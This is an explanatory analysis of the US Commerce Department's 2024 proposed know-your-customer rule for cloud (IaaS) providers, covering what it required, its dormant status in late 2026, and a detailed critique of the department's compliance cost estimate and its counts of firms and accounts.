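# Compliance costs of know-your-customer rules for cloud computing providers

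## What the proposed rule asked of cloud providers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are. A bank, for example, asks for a passport before it opens an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for companies that rent out computing power over the internet. American providers would have had to identify their foreign customers, keep records on them, and report any who trained a large AI model. The department put the cost at between about $270,000 and $172 million a year, and industry groups said this estimate was far too low.

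The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, proposed the rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule has not taken effect, but its text is still the place to start, because the cost of a rule depends on what a firm must do and for how many customers.

### Infrastructure as a service and its chain of sellers

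Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting servers, storage or networks on which the customer can run software of its own choice. The provider owns and maintains the machines. A webmail service is not IaaS, because the provider supplies the program and the customer only uses it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took its definition of IaaS from an earlier executive order and read it broadly. The definition covers free trials as well as paid accounts, and both virtual private servers (slices of a machine that many customers share) and "bare-metal" servers (whole machines used by one customer). In the proposal's explanatory preamble, the bureau added content delivery networks (which keep copies of web pages close to their readers), proxy services (which relay a user's traffic) and domain name resolution (which turns a web address into a numerical one). It excluded companies that only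 register domain names. The definition requires that customers be able to run their own software on the service. The additions are hard to reconcile with that requirement, since many people who use a domain name resolver never run any software of their own on it. A provider of such services could not have been sure from the text alone whether it was covered.

A reseller buys IaaS from a provider and sells it on, often in smaller pieces, so the owner of the data center may know the reseller but none of the customers further down the chain. Under the proposal, an American reseller counted as a provider, with duties of its own. The bureau could not directly regulate a foreign reseller, so the reseller's American supplier would have had to make it run equivalent checks. A foreign subsidiary of an American provider did not count as a US provider. The same server in Dublin could therefore fall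 under the full rule if the American parent rented it out, but be exempt if the parent's Irish subsidiary did, unless the subsidiary was reselling the parent's services.

### Two executive orders

In April 2015, President Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad. President Trump built on that declaration with Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), a request for comment issued that September, describes the problem the order was meant to address. Foreign hackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, destroy the evidence and move to another service. Investigators may then find that the provider has no useful record of who the customer was.

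Order 13984 directed the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records on them. The order also directed the Secretary to set up "special measures", under which the Secretary could ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreign persons, or by persons in particular countries, after finding a pattern of abuse. It allowed exemptions for providers with good security practices.

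The cost of compliance depends partly on whether providers can check foreigners while leaving Americans mostly alone or must in practice check everyone, and the Department of Commerce asked about this in its 2021 request. Industry had a month to reply, and the department received 21 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the comments, providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a means of payment. The commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers. Most also expected substantial compliance costs, and some thought identity checks would be futile because competent hackers would get around them. Several wanted the department to publish a list of good practices that a firm could follow instead.

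More than two years passed before the proposal appeared. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which added two requirements to the department's list. American providers were to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks, and to make sure that their foreign resellers verified identities too. The bureau combined both orders' requirements in one proposal, dated 29 January 2024, and took comments until 29 April.

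KYC was hardly new to the department. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the proposal, it pointed to similar requirements in other industries, and the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* compared the proposal with checks that exporters already make under export controls and sanctions. But a cloud account differs from most exports in a way that matters for compliance costs, because a customer can often open one in minutes, without speaking to anyone and for very little money.

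### Collecting details and deciding who is foreign

Each provider would have had to write and run a customer identification program, meaning a set of written procedures for collecting, verifying and storing customers' identity details. The Bureau of Industry and Security set a minimum list of what the program had to collect:

- the customer's name, including every name under which a company does business
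- a street address and the places from which the customer will use the service, plus, for a company, the country or state of incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, an account number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address
- a telephone number
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access

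Providers would have collected most of these once, at sign-up, but would have had to keep logging the last for as long as the account existed. The bureau left national identification numbers off the list after commenters objected, on the ground that verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

The bureau wrote in the preamble that providers would collect this minimum from all prospective customers, but the proposed regulation itself requires the listed fields only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The difference is large for a provider whose customers are mostly American. Even the narrower requirement would have affected Americans, because a provider would have needed some information from every applicant to tell who was foreign. It would also have had to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person, and having the applicant tick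 a box would probably not have been enough. The bureau was unsure whether the listed data would let a provider identify foreign customers, and asked for comments on the point.

The proposal defines a US person as a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organized under American law, or anyone located in the United States, whatever their nationality. A Brazilian student who signs up in Boston is therefore a US person, but becomes a foreign customer on returning to São Paulo. A company incorporated in Delaware is a US person whoever owns it, but it falls outside the rule only if all its beneficial owners are also US persons.

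A beneficial owner is an individual who substantially controls a customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. A small software company in Lisbon, for example, might have three shareholders, with 60, 30 and 10 percent, and a managing director who owns no shares. The first two shareholders are beneficial owners because of their holdings. The director very likely is one because of his or her control of the company, although the bureau was still asking for comments on what "substantial control" should mean. The provider would then have to establish four identities for one account, even if the account was for a single cheap server: the company's and those of three people who may never have dealt with the provider.

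### Verifying identities and keeping records

Providers had to verify the details they collected about foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security let them inspect documents, use other means, or do both, as long as they formed a reasonable belief that they knew who the customer was. Each provider's program had to state which documents it would accept, how it would check them, and what it would do if a customer could not produce any.

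The bureau called these procedures "risk-based", meaning that a provider first assesses the risks posed by its services, how people open accounts, the identifying information available to it and its customer base, and then fits its checks to that assessment. A firm that lets customers sign up anonymously and pay in cryptocurrency would presumably need stricter checks than one that serves a few dozen hospitals under signed contracts. This flexibility lowers costs for providers with low-risk customers, but they must still do the assessment, write it down and be ready to defend it, and they cannot be certain beforehand that the department will agree. Whatever the assessment found, every program had to collect the minimum data from the foreign customers it covered.

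The program also had to state when the provider would refuse or close an account if verification failed, and how it would help an honest customer who failed a check or had their identity stolen. The proposed rule required verification before an account opened, but it also required providers to set terms, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring, for customers who used an account while verification was under way. The bureau asked for comments on whether to allow this early access. The answer matters a good deal to a business that sells servers by the minute, since a customer who must wait a day may go elsewhere.

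The proposed rule is also unclear about existing accounts. Its list of minimum data covers potential customers, but the preamble refers to existing ones too, and each provider would have had to tell the department how many foreign accounts it had not yet verified, what it would do about each and when it would shut them off. That suggests the bureau expected providers to verify their old accounts as well as new ones. For a provider with many years of customers, this backlog could be most of the first year's work.

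The provider then had to keep the identifying information, a copy or description of any document it relied on, the methods and results of its checks, and a record of how it had resolved any discrepancy. It had to retain these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, so that investigators could examine an account later found to have hosted an attack. Card numbers, home addresses and identity documents also attract thieves, and the bureau wanted the records protected by encryption or similar means, with access only for employees who needed it.

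Because ownership can change after sign-up, providers had to require customers to report new beneficial owners, and had to recheck periodically that the information on file was still accurate.

### Reporting to the government

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to describe their programs to the government in some detail, but not to hand over customer files routinely. In the first certification form, as the Bureau of Industry and Security described it, a provider would explain the tools it used to verify identities and detect malicious activity. It would also give the number of its customers and of its employees in the IaaS business, describe its foreign markets, list all its foreign resellers, and attest that its program met the standard.

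The provider would have to certify again every year after that. It would confirm that it had reviewed the program and updated it for changes in its services and in the "threat landscape", the bureau's term for broader geopolitical, economic and technical risks. It would also count the times it had failed to verify a customer and record the outcome of each. Between certifications, it would have to give notice of any significant change in its business or program. If the department asked for a copy of the written program, the provider would have ten calendar days to supply it. The department could also conduct its own compliance assessments and request an audit. New providers would have to file before serving their first foreign customer.

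The AI order was the source of a separate reporting duty. If a transaction could lead to a foreign customer training a large AI model that might be useful in cyberattacks, the provider had to report the customer and the training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The bureau left the size threshold for models to later rules.

### Exemption, transition and penalties

A provider could ask to be exempted from most of these duties. To qualify, it had to set up what the Bureau of Industry and Security called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, and the Secretary of Commerce had to accept that program as sufficient. The exemption was meant to replace paperwork with security work. The provider would list red flags, such as suspicious identity documents, odd account behavior, or a complaint from a victim or the police, then watch for them and act on what it found,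 for example by contacting the customer or suspending the account. Its board or a senior manager had to approve and oversee the program.

The Secretary would judge whether the program suited the provider's size, whether it could detect and deter abuse, and whether the provider controlled its resellers. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider voluntarily cooperated with law enforcement and belonged to a consortium for sharing threat data. Before deciding, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.

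For a large provider that already employs a team against fraud and abuse, seeking an exemption could have been the cheaper option. It was also uncertain, because the proposed text set no deadline for the Secretary's answer and let the Secretary revoke an exemption at any time. An exempt provider would still have had to send the department an annual notice about its program and report AI training. Some commenters in 2021 had opposed exemptions altogether because they thought excusing firms from identity checks defeated the purpose of Order 13984.

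The bureau expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule. Providers would also have had up to a year to bring their foreign resellers into compliance. A firm seeking an exemption would presumably have had to apply early in that year, and perhaps start building a customer identification program anyway in case the Secretary refused.

The penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a server that rents for five dollars a month, the maximum is the flat sum, which is thousands of times what the customer pays in a year. For a $100 million computing contract, the maximum would be $200 million. Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for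 individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Violations included running no program, failing to file a certification, and making false statements to the department. The list did not specifically include being deceived by a customer, and because the standard was reasonable belief, a provider that followed a sound program but was fooled by a good forgery would probably have been safe. Still, penalties on this scale give a cautious firm reason to check more than the minimum, which adds costs that a count of the required steps leaves out.

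### The proposal's status in late 2026

None of these duties binds anyone today. The department appears neither to have finalized the 2024 proposal nor to have withdrawn it.

The proposed rule rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The other, Order 13984, which he issued at the end of his first term, is still in force. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice dated 24 March, extends the underlying emergency for another year, lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under it, and records the revocation of Order 14110.

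The revocation removed the presidential instruction to collect reports on AI training and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers. Identity checks by the providers themselves rest on the older Order 13984, so they were unaffected. Part of the reseller duty might also survive, because that order refers to sub-lessees as well as lessees. The department could therefore finish a rule on customer identification without a new presidential order, but it would need some other authority for the part on AI training.

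There is little sign that the Department of Commerce means to finalize the rule. AGORA, an online tracker of AI policy, listed it as proposed and not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on text collected in March 2025. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 names export controls on AI, copper tariffs and drones as the Bureau of Industry and Security's three main projects. The statement covers only the most important rules, so the proposal's omission suggests that it had low priority, but not that the department had abandoned it.

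The Department of Commerce's fuller agenda, the *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, covers November 2025 to October 2026 and sorts rules by stage. An agency that drops a rule normally lists it there under "completed" actions, which include withdrawals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*. A law firm's digest of the department's agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs Trade Remedies Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not mention the cloud proposal among active, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. The digest covers only rules affecting international trade, so the omission is weaker evidence of the proposal's status. But it does include several long-term projects on information and communications technology, the field of the office that was to receive reports of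 violations of the cloud rule. The proposal is most likely still formally pending but inactive.

The 2024 cloud proposal (rulemaking number 0694-AJ35) is separate from the rule on remote access to AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, rulemaking number 0694-AK50), amends the export control regulations, while the cloud proposal would have gone in a different part of the federal code.

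## How the Commerce Department estimated the cost

The 2024 proposal is dormant, but the argument over its cost still starts from the Commerce Department's estimate. The estimate is part of a regulatory impact analysis, the account of costs and benefits that a US agency publishes with a significant rule. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson traces this requirement to a 1993 executive order by President Clinton. The White House Office of Management and Budget oversees these analyses through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) and tells agencies how to conduct them in Circular A-4.

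The Commerce Department made its estimate under the 2003 version of Circular A-4. A revised version applied to rules proposed from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The cloud proposal was dated 29 January, about a month earlier. The White House withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text, so the same guidance would apply if the department finished the rule today.

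### Firms, hours and wages

The department divided the work of compliance into seven tasks and priced each of them in the same way:

*cost of a task = number of firms × share of firms that do it × hours per firm × hourly wage*

For tasks that a firm repeats during the year, the department also multiplied by the number of repetitions, which is the number of new accounts for identity checks and the number of updates for the written program.

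The calculation includes only operations managers, at $118 an hour, and lawyers, at $157, and leaves out engineers, clerks and security specialists. To get these rates, the department doubled the Bureau of Labor Statistics' average wage for each occupation, about $59 and $78.50, to cover benefits and overhead.

The department ran the formula twice. The low case assumes that 25 core providers sell all American IaaS directly to customers, and that each opens 100 new accounts a year that need checking. The high case assumes 1,837 firms with 1,000 such accounts each. Those firms are the 25 providers plus all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers in a census category, most of which, the department acknowledged, probably do not sell IaaS.

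Some tasks happen once and others every year. To add them together, the department annualized the one-time costs, which means converting each into ten equal yearly payments that are together worth the same as the original sum. The payments add up to more than that sum because a dollar paid later is worth less than a dollar paid now. How much less depends on the discount rate, *r*. For a one-time cost *C*, the department's figures match this formula, with the first payment due at once:

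*yearly cost = C × r ÷ [(1 + r) × (1 − (1 + r)^−10)]*

Writing a customer identification program, for example, costs a firm $9,440 once. Spread over ten years, that is $1,256 a year at a 7 percent discount rate, or $1,074 at 3 percent. The department used both rates because Circular A-4 requires them, as OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* explains.

At 7 percent, the seven tasks come to these amounts per year:

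| Task | Firms, low | Each pays, low | Total, low | Firms, high | Each pays, high | Total, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 12.5 | $240 | $3,004 | 1,653 | $240 | $397,308 |
| Developing the program | 20 | $1,256 | $25,122 | 1,837 | $1,256 | $2,307,484 |
| Implementing it (checking customers) | 20 | $3,894 | $77,880 | 1,837 | $38,940 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating it | 20 | $4,872 | $97,440 | 1,837 | $39,624 | $72,789,288 |
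| Certifying it each year | 20 | $1,729 | $34,580 | 1,837 | $3,617 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | 6.25 | $2,093 | $13,082 | 1,378 | $2,093 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports | 6.25 | $4,084 | $25,525 | 1,378 | $11,000 | $15,155,250 |
| **All tasks** | | | **$276,633** | | | **$171,710,283** |

The estimates include fractions of a firm because the department applied percentages to the number of providers. In the low case, it assumed that half of the 25 providers would spend time studying the rule and that 80 percent would have to write a program, since the rest already had something equivalent. It guessed that roughly half of all providers have at least one foreign reseller, and used a quarter and three quarters as its bounds. It could not make a more precise estimate because providers treat the names of their resellers as confidential business information.

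Three of the tasks are one-time costs. The department estimated that reading the rule would take a manager two hours and a lawyer ten, and that developing the program would take 80 manager hours and no lawyer hours. For educating foreign resellers, it estimated ten lawyer hours and 120 manager hours, adding a third week to the two it had allowed a manager for developing the program. This estimate is the same however many foreign resellers a provider has.

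### One firm in the high case

Suppose a reseller in the table's high case opens 1,000 new accounts in a year. An operations manager spends 20 minutes on each, which the department rounded to 0.33 hours, so the checks take 330 hours and cost $38,940.

The reseller also updates its written program three times, once on schedule and twice because of major changes in its business or the threats it faces. Each update takes 80 hours of the manager's time and 24 of a lawyer's, at a cost of $13,208, so the three come to $39,624. The annual certification adds $3,617. If the company has foreign resellers of its own, it spends $11,000 processing reports from them, reports about them, and reports on any foreign customers who train large AI models. The yearly share of its one-time costs is another $3,589.

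These costs total $96,770. The average over all 1,837 firms is slightly lower, about $93,500, because the department assumed that a quarter of them have no foreign resellers and that a tenth never study the rule. The recurring work takes 751 hours a year, well under half of a full-time job, so even at the top of its range the department pictured a compliance program that one employee could run part-time with some help from a lawyer.

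Keeping the written program up to date costs this company slightly more than checking a thousand customers. Updates also cost more in the low case, at $4,872 for one update and $3,894 for a hundred checks. This is a strange result for a rule meant to identify customers, and it follows from the number of accounts the department assumed. The cost of updates is fixed, while the cost of checks grows with every account. At the department's own rate, a provider with a million new accounts a year would spend about $39 million on checks, far more than on updates.

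### Why the range is so wide

The high total is about 620 times the low one, mostly because it covers 73 times as many firms. The average cost per firm is about eight times as high. Applying the high case's average cost to just the 25 core providers would give a total of $2.3 million, while applying the low case's average cost to all 1,837 firms would give about $20 million.

The department published neither of these combinations, although the first is surely more realistic for large providers than the department's low case. The low case combines the smallest number of firms, the country's core cloud companies, with very little work for each, only 100 new accounts.

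Annualizing also understates first-year costs. In the high case, the one-time tasks cost $42 million and the recurring tasks $166 million, so if firms did them all in the first year, they would spend about $208 million. In the low case, first-year spending would be about $545,000, twice the published figure. The difference would matter most to a small firm that had to pay these costs before it could open its next foreign account.

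### Checking the arithmetic

Most of the multiplication is correct, and a reader can reproduce every total in the table from the hours and wages. But the department made mistakes in how it combined the numbers.

The published range, $270,672 to $171.7 million, combines a low estimate discounted at 3 percent with a high estimate discounted at 7 percent. Using a single rate would give $270,672 to $170.9 million at 3 percent, or $276,633 to $171.7 million at 7 percent. The inconsistency has almost no practical effect because most of the costs recur every year, and annualizing does not change them. The department also called the costs "cumulative", which could mislead, because the figures add up the seven tasks for one year, not several years of costs. Ten years of the high case would cost about $1.7 billion before discounting.

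A larger error affects the estimated cost to the government, which the department calculated separately from the seven tasks. It assumed 500 notifications, each reviewed by two officials for ten hours at $102.30 an hour, and gave the total as $409,200, but those factors multiply to $1,023,000. The printed total fits 200 notifications, or four hours of review instead of ten, so someone may have revised one of the factors without updating the total. The assumption of 500 notifications is also odd, because the department expected 20 firms to certify their programs in the low case and 1,837 in the high one. Reviewing 1,837 filings at the stated rate would cost about $3.8 million.

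Some of the assumptions are inconsistent. In the low case, 12.5 firms study the rule but 20 write a program to comply with it, which leaves seven or eight firms that write a program without studying the rule. In the high case, there are 184 such firms. Correcting this would add very little to the estimate, because reading the rule is the cheapest task on the list.

A more serious problem is that, in the high case, updating the program costs more than writing it. Each task takes a manager 80 hours, but only the update also requires a lawyer, so an update costs $13,208 and the original costs $9,440. Either the figure for the original is too low or the figure for updates is too high. An error in the update figure would affect the total more, because each firm pays for three updates every year. Cutting the manager's time on each update from 80 hours to 40 would reduce the high estimate by $26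 million.

In the same document's section on small businesses, the department wrote that 8 to 24 hours would be enough to review the past year's compliance, complete the updates and submit the certification. In its cost tables, however, the department assigned those hours to certification alone and added the cost of updates separately. If the passage on small businesses is right, the department counted the updates twice. Removing the separate cost of updates would lower the high estimate from $171.7 million to $98.9 million.

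The department also had to estimate the burden in hours, under a separate law on government paperwork, and it seems to have used midpoints between its two cases. It allowed about 245,000 hours for learning about the rule and for developing and implementing programs, then about 84,000 hours a year for updates and certifications. It counted customer checks only in the initial hours, though the cost tables correctly include them every year. The yearly figure also appears to include one update per firm, while the high case has three. The drop in hours therefore makes the rule look much cheaper after its first year, which the cost tables do not support.

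### What the department left out

These errors could be fixed quickly, but the formula counts only the working hours of managers and lawyers, and estimating the other costs would take much longer.

The department says that implementing a program includes maintaining a secure recordkeeping system and checking customers against government lists of known malicious actors, but its table includes only the cost of the 20 minutes an employee spends on each new account. Many providers let customers open accounts automatically. They would have to change their sign-up process, buy or write software to verify identities, and protect the documents they collect. The doubled wage might cover an employee's desk and laptop, but probably not a new computer system and the engineers to build it.

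The table also counts only new accounts, so it leaves out initial checks on existing foreign accounts and periodic rechecks. The department used the same 20-minute estimate for a student renting one server as for a company with several beneficial owners.

The department left out the costs to foreign resellers because they would fall on foreign companies. American providers would probably still bear some of these costs through lower sales or demands for better terms. But the department expected foreign resellers to comply and so anticipated no further effect, which amounts to assuming that none of them would switch to a supplier in another country. The estimate also excludes all other lost sales and the value of the time customers would spend finding documents and waiting for approval.

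The department combined the costs of reports on AI training and reports from foreign resellers in one line of its estimate, and applied that line only to firms it assumed had foreign resellers. But the duty to report training runs would have applied to every provider. For a company with several foreign AI developers as customers but no foreign resellers, the estimate therefore includes no cost for reporting training runs.

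Other assumptions make the estimate too high. The department assumed that every firm would pay for its own program, although a provider could have adopted another provider's program or applied for an exemption. In the high case, it assumed that no firm's existing procedures would be good enough, which is implausible for companies that already screen their customers for fraud. It also assumed that operations managers would check identity documents, but a trained clerk would cost less per hour, and software might need only seconds for a routine case.

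The Commerce Department's low estimate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes very few accounts and no spending on systems. The high estimate could be too high or too low. It includes many firms that would have had nothing to do under the rule, but it also assumes that each of the world's largest cloud companies would gain only 1,000 new accounts a year that needed checking.

### Benefits and alternatives

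A regulatory impact analysis should weigh costs against benefits, but the department did not put a dollar value on the benefits, saying it lacked the data. It described the harm that foreign hackers do with rented American servers and called its potential costs "undoubtedly high". The omission is understandable, since nobody knows how many attacks use American IaaS. The department would also have had to estimate how many of those attacks identity checks would prevent, or how much sooner investigators would catch the attackers.

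When analysts cannot measure a rule's benefit, they sometimes calculate how large it would have to be to cover the cost. The department did not do this, but its figures allow it. At the low estimate, the rule would have to prevent about $277,000 of damage a year, which a single serious break-in could easily exceed. At the high estimate, it would have to prevent about $172 million a year. The rule is therefore easy to justify at the low estimate but debatable at the high one, and the department's analysis gives no reason to prefer either.

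The department considered few alternatives. It ruled out doing nothing because two presidents had ordered it to propose regulations, and it rejected an exemption for small firms because attackers could move to whichever providers were exempt. Both arguments are reasonable, but the department did not estimate the cost of either alternative. It could easily have done so with its own formula. Estimating the cost of checking only customers who spend above a certain amount, for example, would mainly have required changing the number of accounts.

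### How much precision the estimate can bear

Whether these faults matter depends on what the estimate is for. Dudley (2023) quotes a White House primer that gives regulatory analysis two goals: to establish whether a rule is "necessary and justified" and to find the least burdensome and most cost-effective design. The department's analysis does little for the first goal because it has no figure for benefits, and little for the second because it estimates the cost of only one design.

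Dudley also writes that such analyses must be transparent about their assumptions and evidence, and the department did fairly well on this. It printed the basis for each line, admitted where it was guessing and asked for comments on the weakest numbers. In many of the "evidence" entries, it stated only that a number was an estimate, but a critic who thinks a check takes five minutes, or two hours, can put that figure into the formula and recalculate the total.

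The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has recommended that agencies publish back-of-the-envelope estimates for several versions of a rule well before they propose one. It suggested that showing the direction and approximate size of the differences between versions might be enough. The Commerce Department's estimate for the cloud rule is about as rough, but it came with the finished proposal and covered only one version.

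Cost estimates also help determine how closely the White House reviews a rule. Graham, who then ran OIRA, explained in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* that rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more have generally counted as "economically significant". President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, just above the cloud proposal's high estimate. President Trump has since repealed most of Biden's changes to regulatory review, according to Graham and Noe (2026), so the $100 million threshold probably applies again. The high estimate is well above that threshold as published but just below it if the updates were counted twice, so it shows only that the rule might be economically significant.

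A final rule would now also be subject to Executive Order 14192, President Trump's deregulation order, under which the White House keeps a running total of the costs that agencies add and remove. The White House treats rules as permanent unless an agency gives a good reason not to, so it spreads one-time costs over an unlimited period instead of ten years. In OIRA's example, a single cost of $200 million becomes $14 million a year forever, at 7 percent. In the high case, this method would reduce the yearly share of the one-time costs from $5.6 million to $2.9 million, before any adjustment for inflation, and lower the total by less than 2 percent. Unless the rule qualified for an exemption, the department would have to enter that total in its regulatory budget, which would count costs based on a guess about telecommunications resellers the same way as well-measured ones.

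The department gave its high estimate to the nearest dollar, but the inputs justify at most one significant figure. Changing the discount rate moves the high total by $0.8 million, while doubling either the time for each check or the number of new accounts per firm would add $71.5 million. At most, the analysis shows that the staff time needed to comply might cost between several hundred thousand and a few hundred million dollars a year, depending mainly on how many firms and accounts the rule would cover.

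## How many companies and accounts the rule would reach

The Commerce Department multiplied nearly every cost in its estimate by the number of firms, and the cost of identity checks by the number of accounts as well, but it had poor data on both. Counts of the firms range from 25 to about 17,000, a factor of 680, and the assumed number of new accounts could be just as far off for the largest providers. By comparison, revising the hours a lawyer needs to review a compliance program would only double or triple one input.

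With the department's high-case assumptions about time and wages, its whole model reduces to roughly this:

*yearly cost = $54,500 × number of firms + $39 × number of new accounts*

The first term covers the cost of everything a firm does apart from checking customers. The two terms are equal when each firm gains about 1,400 accounts a year that need checking. If most firms gain fewer than that, the total cost depends mainly on how many firms the rule covers, but the number of firms hardly matters if a few of them gain millions of accounts.

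### Software that is not predefined

The number of companies and accounts the rule would reach depends on what counts as infrastructure as a service. The proposed definition covers services that let the customer run "software that is not predefined". This includes a rented server but not a payroll application, because the provider has already chosen the program.

The cases between these two are difficult, and the Bureau of Industry and Security made them harder by writing in the preamble that the definition includes every service for which the customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware the customer does not control. Taken literally, that sentence drops the software test and would cover webmail. The bureau used this reading to count content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution as IaaS. It left out domain registration because a registrar provides no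 computing resource.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members include web hosts, data centers and domain name companies, objected that the rule could reach almost any online service to which users upload something. If a web page written by a customer counts as software that is not predefined, the rule would cover blogging platforms, and everyone who starts a blog would have to prove who they are. The coalition does not accept this reading but fears that companies would follow it anyway to avoid penalties.

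The coalition also pointed out that "proxy services" might include virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a user's traffic and send it through the provider's servers. VPN customers can choose little beyond the server location. The coalition argued that content delivery networks only store copies of a customer's files. That is true of plain caching, but some of these networks also let customers run small programs on their servers, and that service would meet the test. Even the exclusion of registrars is uncertain, because many of them also sell domain name resolution, and the coalition thought they might count as resellers of domain registries' services.

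Lawyers and trade groups disagreed about whether the definition covered companies that sell "platform" services, which give developers ready-made tools for building programs. BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, read the definition as excluding both platform services and finished applications, and asked the department to write both exclusions into the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called the definition "intentionally expansive" and said it could include platform and storage services.

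The proposed identity checks apply only to accounts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined as formal business relationships in which the provider records the transactions. The checks arguably wouldn't apply to a public domain name resolver that answers anyone's queries without a sign-up, because it has no accounts. That argument doesn't extend to free plans that require registration, since the definition of IaaS includes free offerings.

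### The case for a broad definition

The bureau wanted a broad definition so that the rule would reach the full range of services that foreign hackers can use. Many who answered its 2021 request for comment wanted the same. The Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, made a request that was among the most ambitious. It asked the department to cover web hosts, content delivery networks, domain name servers, registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates*. In the association's experience, people who run pirate sites almost always give their providers false identities. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research center, told the department that cloud hosts should do more to deter illegal activity, according to TorrentFreak's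 *Research Center*.

The department accepted part of the association's list but declined to add registrars. RightsTech's *Rightsholders Want U.S. KYC Proposal to Include Domain Name Services* (2024) noted that rightsholders tried again in April 2024, asking the department to add both registrars and registries.

There is a good argument for a broad rule. An attack may pass through several services, and a proxy can hide its origin whether or not the customer runs any software there. If the rule covered only rented servers, investigators would still be unable to trace the attack past the proxy. But copyright is a weak reason to extend this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined malicious cyber-enabled activity as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them, and showing a pirated film does not obviously do that.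 Payment processors and advertising networks do not rent out computing power.

The rule's breadth also creates a legal risk. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) argued that Congress barred the president from using the emergency powers behind the rule to regulate the flow of information, and that covering content delivery networks would do so indirectly. If a court agreed, the rule would cover fewer services, closer to rented servers alone, and cost less.

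### Counting the firms

The department's lowest count, 25, comes from what it called a supply chain analysis of core providers. The department also judged that four large companies dominate the market. The 25 firms therefore probably serve most customers, but the rule would have put legal duties on other companies too.

The count of 1,837 includes 1,812 telecommunications resellers, which buy capacity on other firms' telephone and data networks and resell it, for example as mobile plans or prepaid calling cards. About 99 percent of them have fewer than 500 employees. The department had no data on how many also sell IaaS. The count includes many irrelevant firms and misses actual IaaS resellers such as IT consultancies that rent cloud servers for their clients, because these would normally belong to a different census class.

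The Internet Infrastructure Coalition proposed another class, 518210, which covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. It found "over 17,000 entities" there in 2021 census data. This class is a better match because it lists IaaS among its activities. According to the census description reproduced by World Of Taxonomy, it also includes cloud storage, platform services, technical support for video streaming and the optical scanning of documents, so the count would include a company that scans paper records for hospitals. The class misses firms that rent out servers as a sideline, because it covers only establishments whose main business is of this kind.

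The coalition's 17,000 entities are probably establishments, meaning separate business locations, rather than firms. Mewayz's *Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services*, a summary of industry statistics, lists 11,482 firms with 17,539 establishments. Vertical IQ's *Data Processing & Hosting* also gives 11,482 companies. A hosting company with ten data centers would count as ten establishments but would write only one customer identification program. The coalition's figure therefore probably overstates the number of firms in its chosen class by about half.

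Nobody seems to have published a count of American companies that sell IaaS. The proposed rule would have produced one by requiring each provider to file a certification stating how many customers it had. BSA asked the department to drop the requirement to report customer numbers, arguing that specific people carry out attacks and that totals do not help catch them. BSA may be right about security, but the totals would also have offered the best chance of finding out what the rule cost.

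### Counting new accounts

The department cited no source for its assumption that each firm would gain between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking. In the low case, 20 firms run checks, with 100 accounts each, so the American cloud industry gains only 2,000 such accounts a year. That is hard to believe of an industry that sells worldwide over the internet. The high case implies 1.8 million, which is more plausible as a total, but the department spread it evenly over 1,837 firms, which assumes that a telephone reseller gains as many new foreign cloud customers as the country's largest provider.

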